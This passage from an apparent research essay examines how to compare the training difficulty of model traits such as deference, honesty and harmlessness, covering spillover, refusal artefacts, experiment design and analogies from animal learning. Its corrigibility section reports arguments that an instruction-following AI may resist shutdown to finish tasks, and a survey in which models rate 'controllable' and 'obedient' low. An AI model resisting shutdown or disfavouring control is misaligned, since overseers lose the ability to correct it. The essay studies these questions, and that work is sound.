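Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 40% of a model's responses to fairness conversations admit uncertainty, and these responses also tend to be fairer. If an update using rubrics that reward only fairness makes them 1.2 times as probable, their share rises to 48%, so the model has also become more transparent about uncertainty. The covariance of s and ω is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the 8-point rise.

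Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a random guess, so following it correlated with reward. The equation fit the change closely, but it can't predict spillover before training because ω depends on the update itself.

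Hunter's group measured spillover among 24 traits in three models by training one trait at a time. The traits included honest humility, cooperation, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. Some runs used fine-tuning on 50 examples of a trait, and others used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The group also tried to bring out the traits with prompts alone. After each attempt, they tested the model on all 24 traits. Across the successful attempts, ignoring direction, the average change in the other traits was typically about 27% as large as the change in the target trait.

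That could add up to a lot in a mix of fifteen traits. If each of the other fourteen raised deference by 27% as much as the deference conversations did, and the effects added, together they would contribute 3.8 times as much as those conversations. The true figure is probably much lower, since effects rarely add exactly and some would lower deference. Fine-tuning on cooperation, for instance, made all three of Hunter's models more willing to comply with harmful requests. But because the other traits could still contribute a lot, a deference score from a mixed run is weak evidence about the effect of the deference conversations.

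Some traits probably got more help than others from related traits trained alongside them. Power-asymmetry awareness, anti-hierarchy governance and fairness all concern how people with unequal power or status should be treated, and they have the three largest gains on every score except the ratio. They may be easy to train, or they may have reinforced one another. Deference is also related to some of the eight traits that OpenAI trained but didn't test separately. Bounded initiative means taking reversible steps that people can review, and constraint-honest pragmatism includes not quietly overstepping the model's authority.

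Spillover isn't always mutual either. In Hunter's fine-tuning runs, training on honest humility lowered narcissism noticeably, but training on narcissism barely changed honest humility. The effect of training one trait on another predicted the reverse effect poorly after supervised fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 0.18) and better after GRPO (0.56), so a team has to measure both directions.

Training sometimes strengthens another trait more than the one being taught. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines student models trained on the outputs of a teacher model that prefers a particular animal or city. The students' preferences for similar animals or cities tended to rise too, often by more than their preference for the teacher's favourite. These preferences are much simpler than traits like deference, so the finding is more a reason to check for similar effects in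 those traits than an estimate of their size.

Hunter's results also suggest that the training method affects which traits look difficult. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, supervised fine-tuning failed to move five traits by a set minimum: agreeableness, care for animals, care for the user, honest humility and neuroticism. GRPO failed on only two, care for animals and utilitarian ethics. Some of these traits may already have been near the top of the scale, and each run used a single random seed. Still, a ranking from OpenAI's reinforcement learning may not hold for supervised fine-tuning.

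### Checking for refusals

Trait training also made the model refuse more often, which could have raised its scores without making it better at the traits. On the deference conversations, refusals rose from 5.9% to 10.0%, the largest increase among the seven traits. Even if every additional refusal had raised a score from 0 to 1, refusals would explain only about 4 of the 20.4 points gained.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the models using only conversations that neither model refused. Deference still improved by 20.2 points, from 0.281 to 0.483, and the other six traits also kept nearly all of their gains. Refusals therefore can't explain why deference improved or why it ranked where it did.

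The same check gives weaker support for some of the wider effects. Jagadeesh's group report improvement on an evaluation of scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals. But on the conversations that neither model refused, the trained model scored 0.551 and the baseline 0.549, while the refusal rate rose from 27% to 37% with training. For deception in the model's reasoning, the score without refusals was slightly lower after trait training. Refusing can be the right response in such tests, but a model that refuses more hasn't necessarily become more honest in the answers it does give. The group published refusal figures only for the main run, so some of the spillover in the health-only run may also have come from refusals.

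Refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The rate is still low, but the increase is the only direct sign of how trait training affected conversations that mostly didn't call for the traits.

### Runs that would compare ease

No other group seems to have repeated the seven-trait experiment. Khursheed and colleagues cite it, but they studied what happens when training rewards misbehaviour. Outsiders can't repeat the seven-trait experiment exactly without OpenAI's standard training mix, but they could run a similar one on a smaller open model.

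A team could do this by adapting the generic-helpfulness control, keeping the same conversations in every run and changing only which ones it grades with trait rubrics. To train deference alone, it would apply the rubrics to the deference conversations and reward general helpfulness in all the others. To vary the dose, it would apply the rubrics to an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of the deference conversations. This would also keep the length of training and the share of ordinary data the same in every run.

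With three random seeds for each condition, the full experiment would need 111 runs:

| Conversations graded with trait rubrics | Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Measures the effect of generic training on each trait | 3 |
| One trait, at four doses | Gives a learning curve for each of the seven traits | 84 |
| All traits except one | Shows how much that trait gains from the others | 21 |
| All fifteen traits | Repeats the original mixture | 3 |

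A team that only wanted to compare deference with truthfulness could use 36 runs. It should test every model on both traits to also measure how training each trait affects the other.

The runs that leave out one trait's rubrics would show how much of that trait's gain comes from training on the other traits. If deference still rose from 0.264 to 0.400 without its rubrics, two thirds of its original gain could have come from the other traits. Before training, the team could also compare the model's internal representations of each trait's conversations with those of the other traits' tests, since Li and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning had less effect on prompts further from its training data.

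Rewarding general helpfulness can favour some traits over others. Helpfulness includes following instructions, which is part of deference if deference is defined broadly. If the generic runs raised deference but didn't change truthfulness, deference would have a head start in the comparison. The team could reduce this problem by rewarding only features such as clear writing, and it should report the generic runs' scores for every trait either way.

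The team would also need measurements that OpenAI didn't publish. It should report the number of conversations for each trait and test the original model before any reinforcement learning. For each trait, people should grade a few hundred responses to find the automatic grader's errors, and experts should write some model answers to show how high a score is possible. The deference test should include mistaken corrections, whose errors a deferential model should be able to point out, and orders from people without authority, which it shouldn't automatically obey.

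## Whether a comparison across traits can be fair

Even after all 111 runs, a team would have to decide which differences between the traits to correct for, and the ranking can depend on that choice. A developer might want no corrections, while a researcher might want every one available. A sceptic might reject any ranking of traits, and someone cautious might accept only rankings that hold under many different corrections.

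### Reporting the whole cost

A developer has to pay for rare prompts and unreliable labels, which is the argument for leaving the figures uncorrected, but the raw number of examples doesn't measure that cost. Suppose the team in the running example pays 2 cents to screen a prompt, $1 for a harmlessness label and $8 for an honesty label, which takes some fact-checking. It has to screen 50 prompts to find one trigger for harmlessness, so each trigger costs $1, while a trigger for honesty costs about 3 cents. The 500 relevant examples for harmlessness then cost $1,000, and the 2,000 for honesty cost about $16,000. At these prices honesty costs 16 times as much to train as harmlessness, even though it looked 7.5 times easier by total examples.

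Cheaper labels could reverse the ranking again. If an AI grader labelled both traits for 10 cents an example with the same error rates as before, harmlessness would cost $550 and honesty about $270, even though the model and its learning curves would be the same. A ranking by cost is useful for this year's budget, but it partly reflects current prices.

It is also hard to say how much training one trait takes when a single training set teaches several. The 25,000 mixed examples that taught harmlessness included about 15,000 that taught honesty. Accountants have the same difficulty dividing the cost of a sheep between wool and mutton, and they have conventions for it but no correct answer. A developer can avoid the problem by asking how much extra training it would take to add a trait to the training already planned.

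### Correcting for everything

A researcher who wants to learn about the model might object that prices and prompt frequencies are facts about the world outside the model. On this view, we can learn about the model only from a comparison with equal numbers of trigger prompts, equally good labels and equal starting points.

However, each correction depends on assumptions. In the running example, the corrections turned a 7.5-fold advantage for honesty into a 2.5-fold advantage for harmlessness, and that final figure is wrong if the formula for label noise or the use of log-odds is wrong for this model.

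There is also no obvious point at which to stop correcting. The traits still differ in the length of a typical reply, the variety of situations they cover and how much they gain from other traits trained alongside them. Anything that makes one trait easier to learn is a difference between the traits, so a researcher who corrected for every difference would find all traits equally easy. The researcher should therefore name the differences that the comparison removes and attribute any remaining gap to everything else, not just the model.

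### Splitting and merging traits

People decide where one trait ends and another begins, and their decision can change a ranking. Suppose the team divides honesty into not fabricating sources and admitting uncertainty, with half the test prompts and half the 500 clean-equivalent examples for each. The model starts at 70% on sources and 50% on uncertainty, which average to the 60% the team measured for honesty. After 250 examples of each kind, it reaches 98% and 82%, which average to 90%. If log-odds rise steadily and neither half helps the other, the team can calculate when each half passed 90% by itself:

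| Trait | Clean-equivalent examples to reach 90% | Examples per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Not fabricating sources | 111 | 82 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 362 | 165 |
| Harmlessness | 405 | 113 |
| Honesty as one trait | 500 | 279 |

Honesty needs more examples than harmlessness when it is treated as a single trait. When honesty is split in two, each half needs fewer examples than harmlessness, although the model and the data are the same. There is less to learn in each half, and its count leaves out the examples spent on the other half. Dividing harmlessness into drugs, weapons and fraud would give it the same advantage. Adjusting for the starting rate doesn't solve the problem, because harmlessness then falls between the two halves of honesty.

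Merging traits has the opposite effect. If "good character" required 90% on both harmlessness and honesty, it would take 905 examples if training on one didn't improve the other, so it would look harder to instil than either trait alone.

A sceptic could conclude that rankings of traits are meaningless, because the traits' boundaries are arbitrary and there is no common scale for comparing a refusal to give a bomb recipe with an admission of doubt.

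The boundaries aren't completely arbitrary, though, because the team can test them. It could train a model only on examples about sources and see whether the model also gets better at admitting uncertainty. If both scores rise equally, the model is learning one trait, and splitting it wouldn't reduce the dose. If the uncertainty score doesn't change, "honesty" covers two things the model learns separately. Most cases will be somewhere in between, and training on one trait may affect the other more than the reverse, as Hunter's group found with honest humility and narcissism. There may be no single correct way to divide traits, but some divisions match what a model learns much better than others.

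This matters for deference in particular. In *0. CAST*, Harms writes that for most of his career he thought of corrigibility as a "grab-bag" of desirable properties. He now thinks one simple property generates obedience, caution, transparency, low impact, and willingness to be shut down and modified. If a language model also learns deference as one property, training it to stop on command should make it more transparent too. If it doesn't become more transparent, the model may be learning deference as several separate traits, even though Harms sees it as one.

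### Orderings that hold under different corrections

A comparison can also be fair relative to a stated question. The team would choose the question, list every defensible correction for it, and report that one trait gained more than another only if that holds under all of the corrections. In OpenAI's experiment, for instance, deference gained more than truthfulness on all four scores, but whether deference gained more than fairness depended on the score.

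Harmlessness probably improves more than honesty for each good example, but the team hasn't established that order. Harmlessness is ahead whether the team counts relevant examples, converts them for label noise, or also adjusts for the starting rate in either of the two ways it considered. However, measurement uncertainty could reverse the order. If the true clean-equivalent doses were 630 for harmlessness and 415 for honesty, the ends of their ranges least favourable to harmlessness, and gains shrank as the failure rate fell, honesty would look about 1.1 times easier to instil.

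The weak point of this approach is deciding which corrections are defensible. Critics could reject any ranking by inventing a correction that reverses it, and researchers could protect a ranking by leaving such a correction out. Writing the list before seeing the results makes it harder for researchers to leave one out, and requiring every correction to be relevant to the question makes it harder for critics to invent one. A correction for the total number of examples, for instance, doesn't belong on this list, because how often people ask about bombs doesn't affect how much a model learns from one such request.

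This seems to me the best of the four approaches, though it will often leave a team without a ranking.

### Correcting too much

Roofers fall more often than bricklayers, partly because they work higher up. The two jobs might look equally safe after adjusting for height, but roofers would still fall more often, because working at a height is part of their job.

A comparison of traits can mislead if it tests a rare situation much more often than that situation arises in use. People rarely order a model to shut down, and that will probably remain true. A researcher could make shutdown orders a tenth of the training prompts and find that deference needs no more relevant examples than honesty does. This result would be useful, since a developer could build the same training set by staging shutdowns. But if shutdown orders are also a tenth of the test, the test can't show whether the finished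 model would stop when ordered to after weeks of uninterrupted work, as it may have to.

Vagueness can also be part of a trait. Better drafting can remove some of the vagueness in deference, but some comes from real uncertainty about who may give an order and when a fair warning becomes pressure. Removing that uncertainty would reduce deference to stopping on command, which ordinary machines with an off switch already do.

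A reasonable rule is to correct for a difference between traits only if a developer could remove it without changing what the finished model has to do. The rule allows a correction for errors by careless labellers, whom a developer could replace, but not for errors about facts that no labeller could find out.

Potham and Harms suspect that pretraining has linked the word "corrigibility" to unhelpful ideas, such as ethical reasoning, balancing the concerns of several stakeholders and long-term planning. To avoid these associations, they tell the model about an invented trait called "anapartistic" and define it from scratch. This case is less obvious, but the rule allows it because a developer could do the same. A fair comparison would also try a new word for honesty, in case that helps too.

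### How psychologists compared learning in animals

Psychologists who study animals have faced much the same problem. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, describes how Edward Thorndike gave similar tasks to fishes, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys. The monkeys seemed to learn more than the cats, and faster, but Thorndike thought the underlying processes might be the same in all animals. According to Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness*, most theories of learning also assumed that an animal could connect any cue with any outcome about equally easily.

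In 1970, the psychologist Martin Seligman challenged this assumption. He defined an animal's preparedness for an association by how much input, such as the number of trials, the animal needs before the learned response reliably appears. This measure is essentially dose to criterion. An animal learns a prepared association after very little input, an unprepared one after more, and a contraprepared one only after a great deal or not at all. *Ecological Learning Theory* describes the result as a continuum on which all kinds of learning could be graded.

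Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, gives an example from his own life. He ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise and became violently ill about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him for at least the next 13 years, even though he knew that stomach flu was going around and that the sauce was not to blame. He developed no aversion to the steak or the white plates.

Counting trials doesn't show why one association takes fewer trials to learn than another. If rats learn to avoid a flavour sooner than a noise, they may be predisposed to learn about flavours, or the flavour may have been stronger. It isn't clear how to make a flavour and a noise equally strong.

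*Tilting at the paper mills of Academe* (Garcia, 1981) recounts an experiment that avoids the problem. After electric shocks, rats learned to avoid food of a particular size but not of a particular flavour. After illness, they learned to avoid the flavour but not the size. If flavour had simply been the stronger cue, it should have been more effective in both cases. The design compares each cue only with itself, across shock and illness, so the two cues don't have to be equally strong.

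A team could train honesty and harmlessness by both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, keeping each trait's test the same. Suppose honesty needs fewer examples than harmlessness under fine-tuning but more under reinforcement learning. The methods then suit different traits, and a difference in difficulty between the tests can't explain this reversal. The experiment wouldn't show which trait is easier to instil overall.

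Bitterman faced a harder version of the problem because he compared species. Rats rewarded on only some trials usually keep responding longer after the rewards stop than rats rewarded on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite. But the fish might have been hungrier than the rats, and Bitterman saw no way to make them equally hungry. He therefore varied the conditions systematically. The fish gave the same result when moderately hungry and when much hungrier, so a difference in hunger was an unlikely explanation.

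In general, Bitterman argued, the wider the range of conditions under which one animal shows an effect and another doesn't, the more believable the difference is. Failing to find an effect in one animal is weak evidence of a difference if the effect is unreliable in the other. Rats that keep practising a task after mastering it sometimes find it easier to learn the reverse task, but more often than not they don't, so the absence of this effect in two experiments with fishes meant little. In the same way, if honesty training works in only a third of attempts, two failures with deference don't show that deference is harder to instil.

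The method is still in use, and Abramson (2023) teaches it to students in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, along with how to decide whether a comparison is worth making. Its main drawback is the number of runs it requires. Three specifications, three training methods, three base models and three trigger frequencies make 81 combinations, which for two traits and three random seeds would take 486 runs. Most teams will have to try only a sample of the combinations, and as Bitterman warned, the sample may be too small.

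Fair comparison is in some ways easier with language models than with animals. A team can train identical copies of a model on different traits, and it can apply a new correction to saved results without more training. The learner is also the same for every trait, so the problem is closer to Garcia's comparison of cues within one species than to Bitterman's comparisons between species.

In other ways, traits are harder to compare than cues or species. Garcia measured the same response, avoiding food, for every cue, but refusing a request and admitting a doubt are different behaviours that need different tests. Bitterman could also check his conclusions against evolutionary history. If goldfish and pigeons both showed an effect, he would hesitate to conclude that turtles lacked it. Traits have no such history, although researchers can inspect or change the pretraining data.

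Innis and Staddon (1989), in *What Should Comparative Psychology Compare?*, argue that psychologists should compare the mechanisms behind behaviour instead of performances. For traits, this would mean finding out why one needs fewer examples than another, for instance because training only has to strengthen an existing habit. Unlike a ranking, such an explanation could predict the result for a trait nobody has trained yet.

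### Arguments that deference is easier

The best-known claims that one aim is easier than another concern deference and instruction-following, but supporters of these claims mean different things by "easier". No supporter has published learning curves comparing their preferred aim with the alternative.

| Argument | What has to be easy | What a team could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harms: deference is one simple property | Learning the whole trait from examples of some of it | Performance on kinds of deference left out of training |
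| Harms: a nearly deferential model will help people correct it | Repairing a model whose training partly failed | The dose needed to fix the remaining failures |
| Potham and Harms: the simplicity persists as models grow | Learning the trait at every model size | Learning curves for models of several sizes |
| Herd: developers don't have to specify human values | Writing the specification and correcting mistakes later | Hours of work and the number of cases left unresolved |

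Harms's argument from simplicity comes closest to a claim about how much training a trait needs. He expects existing methods to teach models to imitate deferential behaviour fairly well, at least in familiar settings. But a commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* points out that language models already understand human values quite well and have more trouble applying them consistently. If so, the complexity of human values may not add much to the number of examples a model needs, because it has already learned most of their content in pretraining.

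The claim that a nearly deferential model will accept further correction is about tolerance for error. A trait could need ten times as many examples as another and still be the safer aim if mistakes in training it were easier to repair. Harms has doubts about the claim. He writes that deference may be "anti-natural", so a nearly deferential model might become less deferential over time, and that he doesn't know whether this tendency or the tendency to accept correction would be stronger. In later additions to the post, he says that his attempt to define the trait mathematically failed and that he found a critical flaw in the idea that models would be drawn towards full deference.

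Potham and Harms plan to test whether deference holds up in models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Their paper has no results yet.

Herd's argument in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* is mostly about saving people work. Developers would not have to specify human values, and they could question the system, correct it and rebuild it as it improved. These advantages could hold even if training a model to follow instructions took more examples than training it to have good values.

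A year later, Herd described a problem that also affects how to define the trait. A system whose main goal is to complete its last instruction has a reason to resist shutdown, which would prevent it from finishing. He suggests standing instructions that put accepting shutdown first, openness to new instructions second and the current task third, but says this feels like a clumsy hack. Following instructions and accepting shutdown can therefore conflict, and a low dose for one is no evidence of a low dose for the other.

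Other critics question the comparison itself. The commenter who thinks models already understand human values also argues that a model can't handle complicated requests safely unless it weighs the consequences for other people. Developers would then have to train good values anyway, and training deference would be extra work. A commenter on Herd's earlier post doubts that aligning a system with human values is a coherent aim even in theory. If that is right, instruction-following is easier only because the alternative is impossible, and measuring learning curves would add nothing to the comparison.

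Some evidence suggests that current chat models are less inclined to choose deference than honesty. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from late 2025 to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would want more of each of 173 traits. Most models gave high ratings to becoming more helpful, honest and ethical, with average scores of 3.9 to 5.0. For words such as "controllable", "obedient" and "submissive", the averages ranged from 1.2 to 3.8.

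These answers are weak evidence about training. "Submissive" is an unpleasant word, and the models' apparent preference for aligned traits came partly from a preference for pleasant words. GPT-4o opposed becoming more sycophantic, although people widely criticised it for flattering them. All the models had already been post-trained, so their answers may reflect what their developers rewarded. At most, the survey suggests that deference starts from a lower level. It doesn't show how quickly training could raise it.

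### Checking a published claim

A reader can test a claim that one trait is easier to train than another by asking these questions:

1. **What does "easier" mean here?** A claim about money, examples, writing a specification or repairing mistakes needs its own kind of evidence.
2. **What does each trait include?** If one is much narrower than the other, it may look easier for that reason alone. Scores for the parts of each trait help.
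3. **How many training examples called for each trait?** Without these counts, the result describes one training mix.
4. **How accurate were the labels and the graders, separately for each trait?** An overall error rate can hide a bad one.
5. **What did the model score before training, and after the same amount of generic training?** A final score by itself says little about what the examples taught.
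6. **Does the order hold at other criteria, and with another model or training method?** If nobody checked, the claim applies only to the conditions tested.
7. **Did the researchers correct for something the finished model will still face?** If so, the result may be about a trait that no developer would want to train.
8. **Did they choose the measure before seeing the results?** If they didn't, look for a table of the alternatives.
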